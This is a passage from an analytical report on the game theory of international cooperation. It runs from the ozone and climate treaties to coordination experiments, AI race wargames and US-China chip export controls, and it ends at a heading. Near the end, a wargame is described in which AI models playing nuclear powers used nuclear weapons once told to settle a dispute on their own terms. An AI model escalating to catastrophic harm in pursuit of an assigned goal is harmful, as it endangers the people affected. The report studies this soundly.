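In Barrett's second model, the countries interact repeatedly, so they can threaten to punish a free rider by suspending their own cuts. But suspending the cuts also hurts the countries that do the punishing, and they may prefer to forgive the free rider and start afresh. Barrett considers only threats that countries would carry out despite this temptation to renegotiate, and again finds that agreements do little when many countries share the problem.

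A penalty on outsiders can change the result. A country that joins loses 1.5 on balance, because it gives up 2.5 to make its cut and gains 1 from it. Suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and that each outsider loses 0.3 for every member. With three members, an outsider loses 0.9, so a fourth country still stays out. With six members, it loses 1.8, so a seventh joins, which increases the loss for the countries still outside. Once the agreement has more than five members, it can grow until every country belongs. With fewer than five, it can stall, much as groups in laboratory threshold games often fall short of their target.

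The trade penalty turns the free-rider problem into something like a stag hunt, in which a country's best choice depends on how many others it expects to join.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the five main CFCs by 1999.

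The protocol barred members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling CFCs to them or importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, the remaining non-members had fewer suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for this kind of help. The fund has since committed more than $4 billion.

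Members then repeatedly tightened the rules. The dates below apply to rich countries.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve the use of five CFCs by 1999 |
| 1990 | End the use of CFCs by 2000, and set up the fund |
| 1992 | End it by 1996, and limit the first generation of substitutes (HCFCs) |
| 2016 | Cut a second generation of substitutes (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate |

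Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels advised members at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on which uses of CFCs had workable substitutes. Members could tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covered without ratifying a new treaty, using a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus. The panels and the voting rule are an unusually clear example of coordination capacity because they made each agreement easier to reach than the last.

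Limits on CFCs created a market for substitutes, and the substitutes made further cuts cheaper and governments more willing to accept stricter limits. Companies developed substitutes partly because they expected regulation. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when American regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 as an international agreement came closer. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

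The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and save it about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country did anything. A country in that position has no reason to free-ride. Several governments had cut CFCs faster than the original protocol required, so some of the early progress would probably have come without it.

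Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and use of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

One episode of cheating shows how members could check compliance without inspectors. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. Detection took about six years. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but in Gan's model of an AI pause, the agreement fails once a secret programme could catch up in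 less than seven months.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. It set no targets for developing countries. Bill Clinton signed it for the United States in 1998, but the Senate opposed it and the next president, George W. Bush, rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States and exempted developing countries.

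Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose instead. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30% of the shortfall, but it could avoid this by leaving the treaty. Canada announced its exit in December 2011, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on emission credits from other countries. The exit took effect a year later, just before the target period ended.

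*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that Kyoto's limits were too generous, but that tightening them would not help unless a new treaty could enforce both participation and compliance. If the penalties apply only to members, stricter limits give a reluctant country more reason to stay out.

The Montreal Protocol enforced participation through trade restrictions, but Barrett doubted that governments could do the same for climate. Few products contained CFCs, whereas almost every product takes energy to make. Trade restrictions strong enough to matter would also hurt the countries that imposed them, so countries outside the agreement might not believe the threat. They might also consider it illegitimate. The European Union has since introduced a carbon charge on certain imports. At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, many developing countries complained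 about the harm from such measures, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, Third World Network, 2026).

Barrett preferred to split the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Governments did this for one family of gases when they added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. *Global climate cooperation after 2024* (Clausing, Aldy and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the problem by industry instead. Countries in the proposed coalition would put a price on carbon from heavy industry, with easier terms for poorer members. In return they would get access to one another's markets, climate finance and technology. The paper estimates that this could reduce world emissions substantially, though the coalition would still have to attract its first members.

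### Paris and catalytic cooperation

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. It must submit a new one every five years, more ambitious than the last, and report its emissions and progress every two years under common rules. Other countries can examine the reports, but nobody can punish a government for missing its target.

By Barrett's logic, such an agreement should achieve very little. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, thinks that the free-rider model gets the climate problem partly wrong. In the standard version, a country's gain from acting is

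*g* = *v*[*P*(*A*)] − *c*(*a*)

Here *A* is the combined effort of all countries, *P*(*A*) is the protection it produces, *v* is the value the country places on that protection, and *c*(*a*) is the cost of the country's own contribution. If the cost is greater than the value for everyone, nobody acts without a credible agreement. Yet many countries, cities and companies have taken costly action without any guarantee that others would follow.

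Part of Hale's explanation is that cutting emissions has benefits, such as cleaner air or new industries, that go only to the places that act. Costs and benefits also vary widely. Sweden and Costa Rica can rely on hydropower, and climate change threatens the existence of small island states, while regions that produce fossil fuels have much to lose from cuts. Early action can also make later action cheaper, as when large orders for solar panels bring down their price. Hale calls the resulting process catalytic cooperation because the first to act change the choices of those that follow.

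Adding private benefits to Barrett's example can show how this works. A cut still costs 2.5 and brings the country making it 1 in climate benefits, but it also brings that country private benefits, worth 1.6 for the first of five countries and 1.3, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 for the others. The first country gains 0.1 by acting alone. If its cut lowers the cost for the next country by 0.3, to 2.2, the second country also gains 0.1 by acting. If each further cut lowers the cost by another 0.3, all five countries act without a treaty.

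But the chain would stop after the first country if each cut lowered the cost by only 0.1, because the second country would then lose 0.1 by acting. An institution could still help by subsidising the second country, or by persuading its government that costs will fall. Hale sees the lack of an incentive to start as the main obstacle, and the five-yearly pledges as a way to draw countries in gradually.

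Green (2015), in *Nationally Self Interested Climate Change Mitigation*, goes further and argues that much of the action needed would benefit the states that take it, whatever others do. Free-riding would then be a smaller problem, but the treaty would also matter less, since a country that builds wind farms because they are cheap would build them without an agreement.

### Ten years of pledges

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its annual comparison of countries' pledges with the Paris goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid substantially exceeding 1.5°C. In the best scenario it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The table compares the emission cuts in that scenario with the cuts countries have pledged, both measured from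 2025.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts in the lowest-overshoot scenario | 18% | 45% |
| Cuts if countries fully carry out their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

The difference in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes a year, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). World emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that warming by 2100 would reach 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if the pledges were fully delivered, and about 2.1°C if every longer-term net-zero target were also met. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C under current policies. The tracker's analysts judge that overall progress has stalled for five years, with good and bad decisions cancelling each other out.

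Emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement, by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016 compared with 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected when governments adopted the agreement, and solar power seven times as fast. UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions.

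This evidence supports Hale's claim about falling costs better than it supports the pledging process. The latest round of pledges barely changed the outlook for 2100. If the process were working as intended, countries would have responded to cheap solar power by promising much larger cuts. The slower growth in emissions also cannot show what the Paris Agreement achieved, because solar power might have become cheap without the agreement.

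### The United States leaves

The United States, which had been outside the Paris Agreement from November 2020 to February 2021, left it again on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month, Trump had ordered the country out of 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The convention is the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. Leaving it requires a year's notice, so the United States remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

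American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that this was 70% of the combined increase in countries whose emissions grew. Anne Olhoff, lead author of UNEP's report, expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100, according to Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026).

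André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 climate summit, said on 12 November that no other country had left the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the convention, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026).

A government can also weaken its commitments without leaving the agreement. *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026) describes how Argentina stayed in but, after a two-year delay, submitted a new commitment with a looser limit on carbon emissions. About a third of countries had not submitted a new pledge by the time of UNEP's report. The gap between pledges and current policies appeared to narrow, but mainly because UNEP had removed the abandoned American pledge from its calculations.

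The American exit also weakens the shared means of coordinating. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that the United States has cut its support for climate research and stopped helping vulnerable countries pay for climate damage. American officials did not comment on UNEP's draft and disowned the result. But Gelles and Friedman write that some people are already looking ahead to a possible American return if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. That possibility may give other countries a reason to keep the agreement alive.

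### COP31

The remaining members met in November at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. The summit ran almost 50 hours over time and ended without an overall agreement. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in 2023 to move away from them. It included carbon capture and storage, which critics saw as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

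Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance, and that the EU wrecked the deal by threatening to walk out. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames the failure first on a small group of countries that blocked any wording on fossil fuels. The talks run by consensus, so a few objectors on either side could prevent a deal. Members of the Montreal Protocol could have voted on a similar dispute over an existing limit.

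Delegates did adopt 46 narrower decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. One settled a long dispute over moving a climate adaptation fund from the Kyoto Protocol's rules to the Paris Agreement's. But delegates failed to agree on guidance for future pledges, which matters more for the five-year cycle. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that about 80 countries, acting outside the formal talks, set a goal of getting 35% of the energy they use from electricity by 2035. Such a coalition can act without waiting for the most reluctant country, but it cannot bind that country.

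### Easy promises

Countries usually keep their treaties, and some scholars concluded in the early 1990s that enforcement therefore mattered less than helping governments that had trouble complying. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but rejected this conclusion, because states choose what to promise and often write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. It is more useful to ask how much a treaty changes what its members do.

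Kyoto fits this description well. All 36 countries that fully participated met their targets for 2008–2012, nine of them by using emission credits. But Russian and Ukrainian emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy before anyone signed, so those two countries could comply without any climate policy. The countries that would have struggled most to comply had refused to ratify or had left.

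The same reasoning could also explain why no other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. A government that dislikes its target can miss it without penalty or submit a weaker one, so it gains little by leaving. Hale and Green would reply that many countries are cutting emissions for their own reasons, which still held after the American exit. Countries would stay under either explanation, so membership alone can't show which is right. The steady growth of renewable power supports Hale and Green, and the weak pledges support Downs and colleagues, so both are probably right about different parts of the record.

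Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, answers part of the critique by separating compliance from effectiveness. A country that promises a 40% cut and achieves 30% has not complied, but it may still have changed its behavior a great deal. A country can also comply without changing anything, if it had already reached its target. By this standard, whether countries met their targets doesn't prove that Paris has failed or that Kyoto succeeded.

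The Montreal Protocol is harder for the critics to explain, because it came to require the end of an entire industry and countries still complied. But it was also backed by trade restrictions and funding, which Downs and colleagues would expect of a treaty that requires large changes. Russia kept making CFCs after its 1996 deadline and stopped in 2000, once donors had paid to close its factories.

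Montreal also began with a fairly modest promise, so an easy first agreement can be worthwhile. Its first limits on CFCs encouraged companies to develop substitutes before governments negotiated the next limits. Governments intended Kyoto as a first step too, but it did much less to make deeper cuts cheap, and they failed to agree on a second step at Copenhagen in 2009.

### When rivalry helps

Over the past decade the cost of solar power systems has fallen by 90%, of onshore wind by 70% and of batteries by more than 90%, according to Columbia Business School. Much of this decline came from competition among companies and governments. Sadasivam (2025) describes other countries, led by China, racing to build renewables while the United States withdrew. At COP31 Türkiye signed a memorandum with China for about $15 billion of renewable energy projects. China may care more about exports than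 about limiting warming, but Türkiye's emissions will be lower if the projects replace coal.

A country that tries to get ahead in clean technology lowers its cost for other countries. A state that tries to get ahead in AI by cutting back on precautions instead adds to a danger that its rivals share, and gives them a reason to cut back too. Competition over safety itself would be the exception. If laboratories raced to find better methods of controlling AI systems and shared those methods with their rivals, one country's progress would make restraint easier for others, as cheaper solar panels made it easier to cut emissions.

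## Laboratory experiments and simulated AI races

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols differed in cost, penalties and membership, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition and run the same game again with new players, but the players are usually students who stand to win a few dollars. Simulated AI races put better-informed people in more realistic roles, but they make it much harder to isolate what caused the outcome.

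### The lowest number wins

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), the economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had students choose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. A student earned 60 cents a round, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times the student's own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

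Economists call this a minimum-effort game. It is a stag hunt with more players and more choices, and any number is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it.

Seven groups of 14 to 16 students each played ten rounds in which every student chose a number and then learned only the lowest number chosen in the group. In the first round, 31% of the students chose 7 and 2% chose 1. From the fourth round on, the lowest number was 1 in every group, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing it. Pairs who stayed together did far better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7. Students who got a new partner each round were much less successful than the fixed pairs.

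The payoffs help explain why large groups failed. Raising your number by one costs 10 cents and returns 20 cents if everyone else's number is at least as high, so it pays only if you think the chance of that is above one half. That requires more than 50% confidence in a single partner, but about 95% confidence in each of 14 others who choose independently.

The United States and China resemble a fixed pair of players, which is encouraging, but the comparison holds only if each government can control its own AI developers. If any one of a dozen developers could restart the race, the experiments with large groups are a better comparison.

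For five rounds, Van Huyck and colleagues also removed the cost of choosing high numbers. Nearly everyone then chose 7, but when the cost returned, the large groups fell back to 1. Seeing a player choose 7 when it costs nothing gives the others little evidence of what that player will do when it is risky. For the same reason, an AI agreement that requires neither side to slow down does little to build trust between them.

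### Getting out of the trap

In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) studied groups that had already failed to coordinate. In each group, four students played employees of a firm and chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Students lost 5 points for each hour they worked, and everyone received a bonus for each hour worked by the least hardworking member. The bonus began at 6 points, and most groups fell to low effort within ten rounds.

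Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points. Effort improved, but the large increases worked no better than the small ones. This is surprising because students need less confidence in one another when the bonus is larger. At a bonus of 6, a student can expect to gain from working ten more hours only if they are at least 83% sure that all three others will match it. The threshold falls to 63% at a bonus of 8 and 36% at 14. Perhaps the increase worked partly as a signal that gave all four students a reason to try again at the same moment.

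When the bonus fell again, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there. The payoffs were the same as in the opening rounds, when cooperation had failed, and the main change was what the students had seen each other do. This is the closest laboratory evidence for the feedback loop's central claim, that two sets of players with identical interests can reach different outcomes because of their history. The students had built this record in rounds where effort was costly, unlike the free rounds in the 1990 experiment.

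In a later experiment, *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), Brandts and Cooper added a manager who could raise the bonus or send messages. Messages were more effective than bonus increases at getting groups out of a history of failure. Managers did best when they asked for a specific high effort and pointed out that everybody would gain from it. But states have no manager, so experiments between equals are more relevant.

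In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had pairs of people play a stag hunt. Without messages, the pairs almost never reached the better outcome. When one player could announce an intention first, 53% of pairs reached it in the later rounds. When both could, 91% did, although the announcements were not binding.

In that game a player who took the safe option earned the same whatever the partner did, and so had no reason to lie. A racing state has a reason to lie, because it gains if its rival slows down. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that promises then carry little information, since a player would make them whatever it intended to do. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested this in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001) and found that messages were less effective when each player wanted the other to cooperate whatever it planned to do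 itself. A channel between rivals therefore probably helps less than the 91% suggests, unless each side can also check what the other says.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Scott Barrett, whose treaty theory predicts small or shallow agreements, has also tested how people respond to the threat of a catastrophe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), he and Astrid Dannenberg put students in groups of ten. Each student had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and every chip given up paid each of the ten students €0.05. If the group gave up fewer than 150 chips, each student lost €15. The students proposed a target and made pledges before giving up any chips.

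Eight of ten groups avoided the loss. Groups also did well when they knew the threshold but not how large the loss would be. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group avoided the loss. Those groups still proposed ambitious targets but then contributed much less.

When the threshold is known to be 150 chips and a group has given exactly that many, a student who holds back an expensive chip saves €1 but triggers the €15 loss. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The student still saves €1, but loses €0.15 on average from the added risk and the €0.05 the chip would have paid. Across the whole group, these losses add up to €2. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though everyone agrees on how bad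 the disaster would be.

Narrowing the range reverses this. With these stakes, the expensive chip becomes worth giving up once the range is less than about 16 chips wide. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width, and behaviour changed sharply. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow, but almost never when it was wide.

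If AI has a similar threshold, agreeing that it exists may do little to stop a race. Governments would need a fairly precise shared measurement of how close they were to it, which is a form of coordination capacity. The students got no warning as they neared the threshold, whereas AI developers might see accidents or alarming test results. But the students gained nothing from being ahead of each other, so cooperation could be harder in an AI race than in this game, even with a known threshold.

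### Intelligence Rising

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI, teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and a large technology company from each country. Every turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions and decides where to direct its research effort, in secret if it wishes. A facilitator works out the results, sometimes with dice. A team that builds the most advanced kind of AI has to roll dice to find out whether the system is safe.

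*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences had up to 60. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

In most games the two states raced through their companies, by funding them, backing them or buying their services. In a large minority they raced directly, often after nationalising a company. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop advanced AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources cheated.

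Players had the best prospects when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time, and then agreed on strong verification. States that waited until the last turns to negotiate usually failed. This pattern fits the feedback loop, in which early cooperation creates the means for later agreements. But it would also appear if some groups simply contained more cooperative people, who built trust early and signed treaties later, and the game cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

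In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from building advanced AI. The facilitators thought a state would be less likely to do this if it already had a promise that it could keep its own government and values, whoever built advanced AI first. They also found that a change of American president could wreck agreements that had taken several turns to reach.

Openness had mixed effects. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Yet building up military power in plain view seemed less destabilising than building up cyber power, which teams could hide. The mathematical models suggest one reason why publishing research might not calm a race, which is that rivals may learn they are nearly level.

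No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This happened even though many of the players were already worried about AI. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where such worries are common. But players with ten minutes left in a game have no future relationship to protect and may deploy just to see what happens. Some groups did pause development earlier, which often prevented a catastrophe.

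Three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, reported these patterns from memory. They had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act, and so that treaties are easier to break when players put little effort into verification. The game is therefore not independent evidence for either effect. Sometimes a single judgement by the facilitator changes the course of a game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

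### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's exercises focus on one decision. In Two Moonshots, players act as senior American officials who must recommend a course of action to the president. They first learn from intelligence reports that China has started a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company tells the government that it has achieved AGI and asks for support.

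Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that, across six runs, players' advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Views of that advantage also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about the threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

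Some players saw something like a prisoner's dilemma, while others with the same briefing saw a stag hunt. A better estimate of the first mover's advantage could therefore change policy even if Washington's trust in Beijing stayed the same, and many players wanted the government to be able to make such an estimate quickly. But the exercise doesn't prove that players' beliefs about this advantage caused their advice, because someone who already favours confronting China may find a lasting advantage easier to believe in.

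RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and social crises covers 26 similar games from the same programme, played between April 2025 and May 2026, typically with 10 to 16 people for two hours. Participants came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included people who had served in government, business and civil society leaders, and AI policy specialists. Participants found no easy way to choose between keeping pace with China, which could worsen instability at home, and slowing down, which could lose ground abroad.

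A third scenario, Cyber Surprise, shows how fear can push players towards an attack. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentator's account, describes six sessions in which a new Chinese AI system rapidly repairs the weaknesses that let American intelligence into Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the United States, and the evidence points to China without proving it. Many players argued for sabotaging the Chinese system, or for using the remaining access before it disappeared. They had little time to respond, little reliable information about what the system could do, and almost no means of verification. Running the scenario with a working channel to Beijing would test whether they escalated because they lacked the capacity to coordinate.

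Players in Two Moonshots respond to a scripted Chinese programme, but no Chinese team responds to them, so the exercise covers only half of an arms race. Another RAND game, Breakwater, covers the competition as it unfolds. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), researchers designed it to study when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow its rival, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND presents the lessons from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

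### Students, experts and game designers

These experiments compare many groups that differ in one known respect. If pairs succeed where groups of 15 fail, or groups succeed when they know the threshold but fail when they don't, the cause is fairly clear. It is uncertain whether the same effect would occur among governments, and how large it would be. The students risk small sums of money, far less than a president risking a war, and they know exactly what every outcome pays, while governments have to guess.

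In the expert games, it is unclear what caused the results. For example, War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a wargame in which AI models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models avoided war in the first version, and again after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. The designers had run each version only a few times and could not tell which difference in the rules explained why their results differed from Payne's. They add that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they reviewed lacked adequate statistics and control runs.

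AI models may behave differently from diplomats, but human players also respond to the goals on their briefing sheets. A team that can win only by finishing first will probably race, whatever its members think about AI.

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations. More runs would help only if designers used them to compare conditions. For example, if half the groups in one scenario had a trusted inspection report and the other half did not, even a few dozen sessions could reveal a large effect.

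### Where the loop has experimental support

The link from capacity to restraint has the best support. The evidence includes the experiments with messages and a test of monitoring, *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009). Students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and saw only an imperfect signal of what had happened in each round. They cooperated less as the signal became less reliable. But monitoring exposed no secrets in that game, so the experiment leaves out the danger that makes governments refuse inspectors.

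Some groups kept working hard after Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus, which also supports the idea that restraint makes later restraint easier. As group members coordinated, they clearly gained more reason to expect the others to comply, which is one kind of coordination capacity.

The other kinds did not have to grow, because the researchers supplied them. Students never had to build the message channel, pay for it or agree on what counted as a breach. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models this missing stage. Each state first decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, then chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat. In the model, restraint can fail even when both states prefer it, if one doubts that the other will make its actions verifiable. Verification also becomes less effective as AGI appears close. The late collapses in *Intelligence Rising* look similar,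 but the model is theoretical and those games were not designed to test it.

The reverse link, in which racing destroys the means of coordinating, has the least support. None of these laboratory experiments let a player who feared falling behind cut off communication, disable monitoring or hide its own work. An experimenter could add those options to an ordinary two-player stag hunt, make monitoring cost money in every round, and require several rounds to restore it after either player switches it off.

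## Chip export controls and China's countermeasures

Since October 2022, the United States has limited the chips and chipmaking tools that China can buy, and China has limited exports of metals that foreign manufacturers need. The dispute is a test of whether racing destroys the means of coordinating, a link that the laboratory experiments left out. If the link holds, each restriction should make the other side race harder and leave both countries with fewer ways to reach an agreement.

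| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools | |
| July 2023 | | Announces export licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Tightens the chip limits | |
| December 2024 | Restricts fast memory and more tools | Bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs, and blocks a weakened Nvidia chip | Requires export licences for seven rare earths |
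| September–October 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries | Extends rare-earth controls to foreign-made goods |
| November 2025 | Suspends the blacklist extension | Suspends the October controls |
| January 2026 | Opens the way to licensed sales of the Nvidia H200 | |
| June 2026 | Bars foreigners from two Anthropic models for 18 days | |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented computing power abroad | Threatens countermeasures |

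### What Washington restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issues the American rules. Its 2022 rules covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly with other chips, because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions of its best chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion, so the rules could cover a chip for its processing power alone. BIS said both sets of rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

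BIS measures processing power as total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main limit was 4,800. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800.

A ban on chips achieves little if the buyer can make its own, so BIS also restricted the machines that make them. In December 2024 it extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and claimed authority over more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also added 140 companies and other organizations to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) describes the aim as impairing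 China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and AI.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, presented it as a way to keep the technology from adversaries while sharing the benefits with partners. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported Nvidia's reply that the rule would squander America's advantage by stifling competition. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect.

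### Metals and self-sufficiency

China's first countermeasures used its dominance in minor metals. Gallium and germanium go into specialised chips and optical equipment, and from August 2023 exporters needed a licence to ship them. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington issued its memory-chip rules, Beijing banned sales of both metals to the United States. It cited national security, as Washington had, but the timing suggests retaliation.

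Rare earths gave China much more leverage. These 17 metals go into strong magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machinery, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. The export licences it introduced in April 2025 were a response to Trump's tariffs, so they are not evidence that chip controls provoke retaliation.

The exchange that autumn is better evidence. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its blacklist to any company at least half-owned by companies already on it, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Ten days later, China announced that foreign firms would need its permission to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and that it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Trump threatened an extra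 100% tariff. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, each government suspended its newest controls for a year.

The escalation stopped because the United States and China could each quickly hurt the other. This made it resemble deterrence, since a simple spiral would have continued. But both countries are trying to become less vulnerable. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and China is building its own chip industry. If each learns to do without the other's supplies, each will have less reason to back down next time.

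China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of the *Made in China 2025* plan a year later. The controls probably added urgency. The fund's third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than either of the first two. The controls also gave Huawei and other Chinese chip designers customers who would have preferred Nvidia. In 2025, after Washington lifted its block on the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They were apparently willing to give up some computing power in the short term to become less dependent on American chips.

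### Licensed sales of the H200

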